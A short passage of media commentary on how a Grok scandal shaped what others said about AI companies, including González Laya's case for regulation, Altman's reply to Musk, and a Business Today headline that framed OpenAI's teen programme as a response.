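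The Grok scandal had a clearer effect on what other people said about AI companies. González Laya could use it to argue for regulation without explaining the technology, and Altman could use it to answer Musk. Business Today put the scandal in a headline above remarks that didn't mention it, which made OpenAI's existing programme for teenagers look like a response to the week's news.
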